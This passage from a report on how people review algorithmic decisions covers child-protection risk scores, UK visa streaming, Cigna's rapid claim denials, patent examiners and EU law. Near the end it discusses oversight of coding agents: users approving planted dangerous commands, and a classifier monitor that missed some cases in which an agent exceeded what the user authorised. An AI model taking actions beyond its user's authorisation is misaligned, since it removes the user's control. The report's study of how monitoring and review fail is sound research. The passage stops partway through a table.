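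The Colorado results also make it harder to decide whether to hide the score from people who review uncertain cases. The score helped most in Colorado when the team was unsure, whereas showing the model's prediction on a deferred case did little good or some harm in the wildlife and fact-checking experiments. This may be because the Colorado score summarised records that the team would otherwise have had to search, so it saved work as well as providing a prediction. An office that hides the score might keep this benefit by giving reviewers a short factual summary of the family's history, but none of these studies tested that.

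A more basic problem with automatically closing reports at low scores is that the Colorado model doesn't take into account what the caller has just said. A child with no previous contact with the agency could get a low score even when a teacher has just reported clear signs of sexual abuse, and state law would require an investigation. An office using a model like this would need someone to read the allegation before closing a report because of a low score.

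## What transcripts and override records show about caseworkers

The child protection trials measured what happened after teams saw a score, but they provide little evidence of how people used it. In Douglas County, however, researchers recorded the meetings where teams discussed scores. In Allegheny County, a software fault displayed incorrect scores for a time without the staff knowing, so researchers could check whether staff followed those scores.

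### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings held soon after the county introduced its tool. The county videotaped 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. They went through the family's past contact with child protection and the courts, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and they were supposed to consider it before finalising their decision.

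This order prevents copying, but it also means that the score arrives when the team has largely made up its mind.

When the score agreed with the team, someone would say it "sounds about right" and the team would move on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. So when the team and the model were both wrong, the score could only have made the team more confident.

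Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated people. One caseworker called them "useless", and another said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." After a long discussion of a complex referral, one team opened the score, saw an 8 and said that was about how they felt too.

The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal from home at each score. A team could have used these percentages to decide how much risk justified an investigation, then compared each child's risk with that threshold. Nobody in the transcripts discussed the percentages, and teams seem to have used the midpoint of the scale as their threshold instead. This may not have made their decisions much worse, because the predicted chances differ only moderately across the middle of the scale.

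### Explaining away a score

When a score conflicted with the team's view, people usually looked for reasons why the score was wrong. They gave three kinds of reason:

- **Too much history.** A team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** A team thought a score was inflated because of the parents' drinking, when the new report said that they had been sober for two weeks.
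- **Missing context.** Teams justified four decisions to close a referral by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had already been referred to a counsellor.

Some of these reasons were better than others. A caseworker who cited something in the new report was adding information, because the model didn't use that report. Remarks about how the model weighted drinking were guesses. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. One caseworker expected a low score because the only thing on the family's record was a drink-driving charge, but the model didn't use parents' criminal records.

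A team that looks for faults only in the scores it disagrees with will tend to leave its own mistakes uncorrected, even when each reason it gives is sensible.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both, people returned to a doubt about the facts after seeing it. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After a score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation.

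The German radiologists in the PRAIM study also judged each case first, and they changed their minds 1,077 times after a warning. Each warning marked a place on the image for them to re-examine, whereas a score of 19 gives a team no specific thing to check.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated children with higher scores more often, and found no significant relationship. The coefficient in their logistic regression was −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04. The estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with the odds of an investigation being about 60% lower, or about 80% higher, for a child scored 15 than for a child scored 5. But the larger trial in the county found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

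The transcripts come from one county early in the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see a score, so the rate of two changes in 207 understates how often a visible score changed a decision. The caseworkers trusted their own discussion more than the tool, though Eiermann and colleagues found no hostility to it.

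### When Allegheny County displayed the wrong scores

Caseworkers who explain away correct scores might also be good at resisting wrong ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova tested this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a fault in Allegheny's system. When the software calculated a score, its database queries sometimes returned zero instead of a count or a "yes", so a family with a long record could appear to have a short one. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct information in the county's records.

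The county later recalculated the scores, so the researchers had both the displayed score and the correct one. They compared referrals with the same displayed score. If screeners had relied only on that score, they would have investigated the same share of these referrals whether the score was right or wrong.

Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After these investigations, the county accepted for services more than half of the referrals whose scores had been shown too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Because deliberately showing screeners wrong scores would be unethical, this accident is probably the best available evidence that people with discretion can catch a machine's errors.

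However, screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing that a score was wrong, by ignoring the score and reading the family's records. Staff clearly didn't ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the referrals whose correct score called for a "mandatory" investigation, up from 58% of similar referrals before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

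The fault also didn't affect families at random. In a 2022 re-analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers compared referrals scored too low with correctly scored referrals that should have had the same score. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for the underscored referrals. If screeners had only corrected the error, the odds would have been equal. The underscored cases were probably more serious in ways the correct score didn't capture. They were also more likely to lead to services, so the screeners' decisions still look good, but the fault's effect on screeners is harder to isolate.

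### Overriding a "mandatory" investigation

Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral with a "mandatory" flag, which marked the top of the scale. They still closed 34% of all flagged referrals and 43% of those flagged by mistake.

The difference is in the right direction, but it is weak evidence. Wrong flags were rare. The 2022 re-analysis found only 41, so the margin of error on a figure like 43% is about 15 percentage points. The re-analysis even found possible signs of automation bias, because staff seemed more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

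*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found a similar asymmetry in 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. At the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. Adjusting for the allegations, the people involved and the supervisor reduced the difference to 12 points. With the same adjustments, staff were only 4 points less likely to investigate when the score was too high than when it was correct.

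Staff may find it easier to spot a score that is too low, or they may care more about missed children than about needless investigations. The approval rule also encourages this pattern, because a screener who thinks a low score is wrong can often recommend an investigation without permission, while one who thinks a flag is wrong has to persuade a supervisor. In the emissions experiment, extra work also discouraged people from disagreeing.

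These results show a serious risk in closing low-scoring referrals automatically. The fault mostly made scores too low, and the staff who compensated for it could do so only because they read every report. Staff investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores. If the model had closed those referrals automatically, nobody would have seen the families whose records the software had missed.

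### What screeners knew that the model didn't

Most flagged referrals had earned their flags, yet staff closed about a third of them. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on what the staff knew. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny in July 2021. (The Cheng in this study is Hao-Fei Cheng, and Chouldechova's co-author is Lingwei Cheng.)

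In one referral, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a boy in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the screener correctly predicted a very high score, which turned out to be 20. Even if the score was an accurate prediction, the screener saw no use in investigating the boy's home because he was already locked up.

Another report was about a mother allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool displayed a low-risk notice, but the screener considered the allegation serious, found a similar one in the family's history and wanted to override the notice. In a third case, with a score of 11, the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and untreated dental problems, though any one or two of these wouldn't have been enough.

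Screeners also knew of divorced parents who repeatedly reported each other with nothing to support the allegations, and of anonymous callers who repeated allegations the agency had just investigated and found baseless. A model that counts past contact with the agency can treat each of these calls as another sign of risk.

Some of their beliefs about the model were less reliable. Several thought that it scored families higher for receiving public benefits and missed families who used private insurance and private therapists. The second belief is plausible, since the model used county records. But according to the county's documentation, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. A supervisor suggested that other records, such as those of public mental health care, might still raise the scores of families on benefits.

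Screeners were also assessing something different from what the model predicted. The model predicted removal from home within two years, while screeners asked whether there was food in the house, whether the child felt unsafe and whether the parents were drunk or high. Some pointed out that children can enter foster care because of a conflict with their parents, without any abuse. Others noted that many children in real danger never enter it. An override can therefore be correct about a child's current safety but count as an error when measured against later removal.

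### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions by itself, with the county investigating every child in a referral scored 15 or higher and nobody else. Allegheny later sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures, including the share of children with a "mandatory" score.

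| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 and above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The workers' gap was less than half what the tool would have produced with a threshold of 15. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the threshold would also have led to investigations of many more children of both races. But the tool's gap would still have been larger than the workers' if only the "mandatory" cases had been investigated, and there were far fewer of those than the workers investigated. The 2022 re-analysis of the score fault made a better comparison by using the tool to select the same share of referrals for investigation as the staff did. The gap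 between referrals involving Black children and all others would then have been 15 points, compared with 9 for the staff.

The disparity in workers' decisions hardly changed when the tool arrived, so "reducing disparities" here means avoiding a disparity that a hypothetical rule would have introduced. But Rittenhouse and colleagues, using ten years of data, found that the gap in the county shrank.

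Cheng and colleagues think workers achieved the smaller gap largely by discounting long histories of contact with public services, which are more common among Black families. Some also tried to allow for biased reporting. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". This explanation is plausible, but the researchers interviewed participants three to five years after the decisions and showed them statistics about the gap before asking for their thoughts.

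A smaller gap is an improvement only if workers are also protecting the right children. The original paper found that the tool alone would have been more accurate than workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected data, the workers were slightly more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither the workers nor the tool had a clear advantage. The accuracy measure was crude. It counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. Both outcomes can depend on whether the agency investigated.

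Discretion doesn't always favour Black families, either. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced the racial gap among low-scoring children.

Cheng and Chouldechova examined whether staff treated similar referrals differently by race. While the fault lasted, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child with the same displayed score. But scores for White children were more often too high, and those for Black children were more often too low. Adjusting for this removed the gap. After the county fixed the fault in February 2019, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points. It fell to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points when they adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor.

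They attribute the remaining gap to these differences between referrals. Bias could still enter earlier in the process, since the allegations depend on who reports which families and for what. The re-analysis of the score fault also adjusted for the type of allegation and other factors, and still found that staff were more likely to investigate Black children at the same level of risk. The two studies used different adjustments, and it isn't clear which set is better.

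### Experienced and inexperienced screeners

If discretion mattered only because it brought in new information, the outcome of a referral wouldn't depend on which screener took the call. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 76 screeners who handled 28,736 referrals between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced. Sixteen were juniors who had started after it was introduced, and the other 49 were temporary or occasional staff.

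Junior and senior screeners received referrals with almost the same average score, but the seniors screened in more of them for investigation at every score level. For a referral scored 13, close to the average, a junior screener was about 6 percentage points less likely than a senior one to screen it in, after adjustment. If the juniors had matched the seniors, the county would have investigated roughly 580 more families over the three years.

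Juniors also followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for juniors and 0.8 for seniors. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, which might explain part of both patterns. The study had no good measure of which group made better decisions.

Experience made no measurable difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. When a displayed score was too low and carried no flag, seniors were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was correct, and juniors were 15 points more likely. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova had worried that only people trained before the tool arrived would know how to read the records for themselves. The juniors' results are reassuring, but supervisors reviewed every recommendation and made the final decision, so they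 may have caught errors that some screeners missed.

### Information and inconsistency

Discretion lets a screener spot a missing record, but it also lets two screeners treat the same family differently. A rough comparison using Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates suggests that decisions responded more to the facts of the case than to the screener's experience. At the same displayed score, a hidden error that made the score too low changed the chance of an investigation by 12 points, while having a junior instead of a senior screener changed it by about 6. But this comparison makes discretion look better than it is, because individual screeners surely differ from one another by more than the junior and senior averages do.

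The case for discretion is strongest when the reviewer has facts that the model lacks. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the correct records, and could ask a colleague at the next desk. A reviewer who saw only the model's inputs and score would have had little chance of catching the fault, because the inputs were wrong. An organisation that sends borderline cases to people should give them access to the original records and a way to contact the person who made the report.

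The case for overriding a score is much weaker when people reinterpret the same facts or guess at how the model works. The Douglas County teams did this when they dismissed a score because they thought it gave too much weight to alcohol. They may sometimes have been right, but two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same file.

Allegheny already required supervisors to document their reasons for overriding a "mandatory" flag. An agency could also ask for a specific fact that the model didn't have, such as "the child is in custody" or "we investigated this allegation last month". That would allow the most useful overrides and make the others harder to justify. None of these studies tested such a rule, and busy staff might learn to write whatever reason gets an override approved.

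## What logs of high-volume review show about workload and rubber-stamping

Visa officers, insurance doctors and programmers supervising AI agents often have minutes or seconds for each decision. They make so many decisions that logs of their work can reveal habits that a few recorded meetings wouldn't. The logs usually include the machine's proposal and the person's decision, and sometimes how long the decision took. They rarely show who was right, so it is hard to tell a careful reviewer working with a good machine from one who approves everything.

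### Red, amber and green visa applications

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications by risk. The tool worked through yes-or-no questions about each applicant, using data on known abuses such as breaches of visa conditions. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined two of the offices that used the tool.

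Green meant low risk, amber meant that the evidence was limited or evenly balanced, and red meant that refusal was more likely. An officer decided every application, but the colour affected how much attention it got. Amber and red applications needed more scrutiny, which could include verifying documents or telephoning a claimed employer, and each colour had its own daily target. The figures for visitor visas in Croydon in January and February 2017 were as follows (the last row assumes a seven-hour working day):

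| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Refused | 3.6% | 18.9% | 51.4% |
| Target decisions per officer per day | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Minutes per decision at that target | 5.6 | 12 | 17 |

The tool's amber rating served as its uncertainty band. But officers refused fewer than one in five amber applications and about half of the red ones, so many of the borderline cases were probably rated red. Giving red applications the most time therefore made sense.

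Istanbul had similar targets and a fourth category, "super green", for applications that needed little or no judgement. More junior staff could decide these, with a target of 100 a day. In November 2016, the office's daily average peaked at 137 decisions per officer, or just over three minutes each. Bolt thought this left little time to consider the evidence carefully, especially in amber and red cases.

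The refusal rate for green applications may have been low because the tool identified honest visitors correctly, or because officers with less than six minutes missed reasons to refuse. Bolt was worried about confirmation bias, in which an officer looks for evidence that fits the colour and gives too little weight to evidence that doesn't. Staff told inspectors they understood the rating was only a guide, and managers called it simply an indicator of risk. But when inspectors disputed decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend those decisions.

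Officers clearly didn't treat red as an instruction to refuse, since they granted 49% of red visitor applications. In the same two months, they granted a larger share of red applications to settle in the UK (72%) than of amber ones (62.5%). The settlement percentages could come from as few as 18 red applications and eight amber ones, so the higher rate for red may be due to chance.

### Checking only the disagreements

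Croydon's checks made agreeing with the tool the easy choice. Managers had to review decisions that went against the tool's colour rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. They did not have to review green approvals, which made up about 55% of all visitor decisions in the table, so an officer who followed a wrong green rating was unlikely to learn of the mistake.

The five managers couldn't handle even the disagreements, since there were over 3,600 in two months and each manager would have had to review about 18 every working day. Bolt found that many of the optional reviews were superficial. In many sampled cases officers also hadn't kept copies of the documents they had relied on, which made it impossible to check the decision properly. Croydon's officers had to do their own photocopying, and their targets left no time for it.

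The inspectorate (ICIBI) examined the tool again in 2020. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* found that the department had not systematically compared decision quality before and after it moved the work to fewer offices. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, but were less comfortable with the combination of high daily targets and grant rates near 100%. The Home Office's *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response* records that the inspectors recommended checks on all three colours, which would have covered the approvals that nobody had to review.

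The tool wasn't used for long enough to find out whether wider checks would have helped. Two campaign groups alleged in a legal challenge that it discriminated by nationality, and the Home Office suspended it from 7 August 2020, as Ross Kelly reported for the technology news site DIGIT. Its replacement appeared to comply with equality law, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations*. The Home Office now routes visa applications by complexity. It maintains that the current system is not a decision-making tool, and inspectors agreed in ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* that it contributes to efficiency. But the streaming tool didn't formally make decisions either. A rating that determines how long an officer spends on a case can influence the result even if the officer is completely free to disagree.

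Canada has automated part of the decision itself. Its immigration department's impact assessment for visitor visas describes a model that picks out the most routine applications and automatically approves their eligibility. An officer still checks for other grounds for refusal, such as a criminal record. Officers decide the remaining applications in full. The model can't refuse anyone, which resembles the Córdoba mammography trial, where the model made final decisions in only one direction. But officers who know that the routine applications are handled separately may view the rest with more suspicion.

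### Poland's profiles and Cigna's denials

Croydon's officers departed from the colour often enough to overwhelm their managers, but officials in Poland's employment service rarely changed what its algorithm decided. The algorithm used a registration interview to assign each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that officials changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases.

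This figure limits how many errors the officials could have corrected. If the algorithm was wrong about 5% of people, officials missed at least 88% of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. If it was wrong about only 0.5%, they could have caught every mistake. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell which is the case, but an algorithm that assigns people to a profile after a short interview is unlikely to be 99.5% accurate. Since some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, the rate reflects both what officials thought of the profiles and what they felt able to do.

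The American health insurer Cigna is a clearer case because there are figures for how long its reviewers spent on each decision. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. If they didn't match, a Cigna doctor could sign the denial along with a batch of others. According to company records obtained by ProPublica, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

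That comes to about 100 hours of work. The average could include some careful reviews, but even if the doctors had spent no time on the other denials, they could have given five minutes to only one in 250. Cigna defended the system as a way to handle claims for common, relatively inexpensive procedures that patients had already received. Each mistake may therefore have cost the patient less, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to open a medical file.

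Policyholders in California sued Cigna over the system in July 2023. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, to decide whether care is medically necessary. That requirement alone would not have stopped what ProPublica described, since a doctor had signed Cigna's denials. The law's requirement that the clinician also consider the patient's own medical history is more useful, because nobody can do that in a second.

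### Patent examiners who get less time

The Cigna and visa figures don't show what the same reviewers would have decided with more time. Research on US patent examiners comes closer to answering this. The US patent office sets an examiner's hours per application according to the technology and the examiner's grade. Promotion reduces those hours, and a senior examiner gets about half as long as a new one for the same kind of application.

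Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied the effects of these cuts in a 2017 paper in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. They followed individual examiners through their promotions, to separate the effects from differences between lenient and strict examiners, and adjusted for years of experience. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. They also rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes a lot of work to justify. The additional patents seem to have been weaker than average, judging partly by how the European and Japanese patent offices had treated the same inventions.

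Promotion reduces examiners' supervision as well as their review time, and it lets some of them approve a patent without anyone else's signature. But grants also rose with promotions that left this authority unchanged, which makes the shorter review time a more likely explanation for the increase.

These examiners grant more patents because the law entitles an applicant to one unless the office can give a reason to refuse it. Finding that reason takes time, so an examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. This isn't automation bias, because no machine recommends a decision to them. For Cigna's doctors, the quickest choice was to deny the claim. A heavy workload therefore pushes reviewers towards whichever decision takes the least work, whether lenient or severe, and an organisation determines which one that is when it designs the procedure.

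### Permission prompts for AI agents

In the last two years, many programmers have started reviewing the actions of coding agents. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts in a long session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August.

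Most commands are probably safe, so even careful users would be expected to approve most of them. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It paid 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command.

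Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals give these results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The designers of fatigue-aware deferral had to simulate this kind of decline. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, so fatigue or habit may not explain the whole decline.

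The experiment is strong evidence that these testers mostly didn't examine what they approved. It is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Real users refuse about 3% of all prompts, so the testers' refusal rate of 13.6% suggests that danger made some difference, although these are different groups of people.

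Users are more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are easier to read than shell commands and come up less often, and users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it contains a mistake. Still, the rejections show that programmers don't approve everything an agent proposes.

The 97% also excludes actions that ran without a prompt because of users' settings. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation that looked only at approvals and refusals would have missed the users who had stopped reviewing altogether.

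### What auto mode sends back to people

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August. It works roughly as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo.
2. A fast classifier looks at everything else and decides whether to flag it.
3. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again with more reasoning, and either allows or blocks it.
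4. The agent looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval.

This is a form of routing, but it involves the user when the agent is stuck rather than when the classifier is least certain about an action. Users are interrupted far less often, which should leave them more attention for each interruption, though Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether they use it.

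In the March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work isn't permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reviews every action carefully.

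Data from actual use also favour auto mode, but less convincingly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its agents more useful.

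### Choosing which code changes a person reads

Programmers traditionally read one another's code before adding it to a product. Agents now write code much faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that output per engineer at the company had grown by 200% in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many changes. If review hours per engineer had stayed the same, reviewers would have spent a third as much time on each piece of code as they had a year earlier.

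Review could be perfunctory even when people read every change. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web infrastructure company Vercel, reports that before the company changed its process, reviewers approved over half of the changes in one large codebase without a comment, and 18% in less than five minutes. The average change waited 29 hours between being ready for review and being added to the code. Vercel calls the quick approvals rubber-stamping, which is probably fair in some cases, but a reviewer can read a three-line correction properly in one minute and have no comments.

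*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team now decides how much human review each change needs. AI agents look for bugs in every change, other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then assesses the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the program that installs updates, always need human review.

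The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without increasing incidents or the share of changes it has to undo. The team reasons that if either rises, it has only moved human work from reviewing to repairing. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later undid fell by over 40%.

These results are encouraging, but it isn't clear how much the routing contributed, because the team also improved its automated checks and probably its models. If the number of changes had exactly doubled while the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes than before. The measure also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed, so a change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success.

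A programmer who writes as paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that all the automated reviewers are the same model, so several of them can miss the same problem with none of the others catching it. In five weeks of logs, he found 51 occasions when a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. He calls this "a signal, not a benchmark", because one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 and some of the bugs may have appeared between the two reviews.

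His objection matters for routing as well as for finding bugs. If the model that assesses risk misses the same things as the model that wrote the code, it will tend to classify the most dangerous mistakes as safe, and no person will see them. The fixed list of code that a person must always review protects against this because it doesn't depend on the model detecting a problem.

### How to recognise rubber-stamping

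An agreement rate means little without an estimate of how often the machine is right. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 suggestions and 99% are correct. A careful reviewer who accepts all the correct suggestions and catches 70 of the 100 mistakes agrees with the machine 99.3% of the time. A reviewer who rejects 1% of the suggestions at random would catch about one mistake, but their 99% agreement rate would make them look slightly more independent than the careful reviewer.

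High agreement with the model is much more suspicious when reviewers see only cases in an uncertainty band. In the example used earlier, the model is wrong on 35% of these cases. A reviewer who agrees with it on 99 of every 100 corrects at most one mistake and lets through at least 34. The agreement rate is therefore informative when an organisation routes uncertain cases to people and knows the model's error rate in the band, but usually not when people check everything.

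The time spent on each case is useful evidence of rubber-stamping when it is shorter than the minimum the task requires. Cigna's 1.2 seconds is below any reasonable minimum. Three minutes for a visa is harder to judge, because an application from a returning visitor with a good record might need no longer. Fast decisions can be careful when the reviewer is an expert and the case is plain. PRAIM's radiologists spent only seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, yet disagreed with some of the tags. Long review times are weak evidence of care, since a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else.

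Planted errors are better evidence because the organisation knows the right answer. Anthropic learned far more from its test than from its 97% approval rate. But the planted errors must resemble the mistakes the machine actually makes. A reviewer could spot an obviously destructive command and still miss a subtle one, just as participants in the emissions experiment caught garbled numbers but not misapplied definitions. Reviewers may also behave differently if they know some of their cases are tests.

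A third sign of rubber-stamping is that decisions and review times don't vary with the difficulty of the case. An attentive reviewer should usually slow down when documents conflict and disagree more often when the machine's suggestion is weak. The measure of difficulty has to be independent of the machine. In Croydon, refusals rose steeply from green to red, but they would have done so even if officers had simply followed the colours. If officers had refused green applications with inconsistent bank statements more often than other green applications, that would have been evidence of their own judgement.

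Even uniform review times can be a misleading sign of rubber-stamping, because people in the emissions experiment caught most errors without spending longer on them. Uniform times are stronger evidence when reviewers also miss the planted errors.

### What EU law asks of reviewers

European law distinguishes between a real human decision and a rubber stamp. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. In guidance that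 it describes as practical, not legal, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated by itself.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare and migration. Article 14 requires the provider (usually the developer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias and disregard the system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and migration, and to August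 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. The provider has to enable awareness, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where the provider does not set the caseload or the targets. A warning from the provider would have made little difference to a visa officer with 137 decisions to make in a day. They also point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although reviewers can also give a machine too little weight, as the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

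Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers responsible. They expect enforcement to be difficult because proving that a reviewer was biased usually requires knowing the right decision, and often nobody does. Records of caseloads and time per case could give a regulator an easier starting point. A regulator could conclude from them that no doctor had reviewed most of Cigna's 300,000 denials, even if it hadn't established which ones were wrong.

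## Fieldwork and case data on informal rule-bending

Reviewers can change which cases count as borderline without overriding the model. There are four main ways of doing this:

- adjusting the inputs until the score crosses a threshold
- recording a justification after making the decision
- ignoring the tool or delaying its use
- changing the tool so that it matches what staff already do

Official overrides usually leave a record, but most of these practices don't. The evidence is strongest for adjusted inputs and weakest for justifications written afterwards.

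### Loan officers who tried again

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software rated the application from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected it if the rating was worse than a cut-off. The officer couldn't override a rejection but could change the details and ask for a new rating.

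On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from someone with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch too poor for approval. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which gave an 11, just enough to pass. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, got another rejection, went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

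Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based mainly on how much they lent and not on whether borrowers repaid. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged. This was a useful test because officers who were only fixing typing errors would have had no reason to change which applications they re-entered.

| | Cut-off at 14 | Cut-off at 11 |
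|---|---|---|
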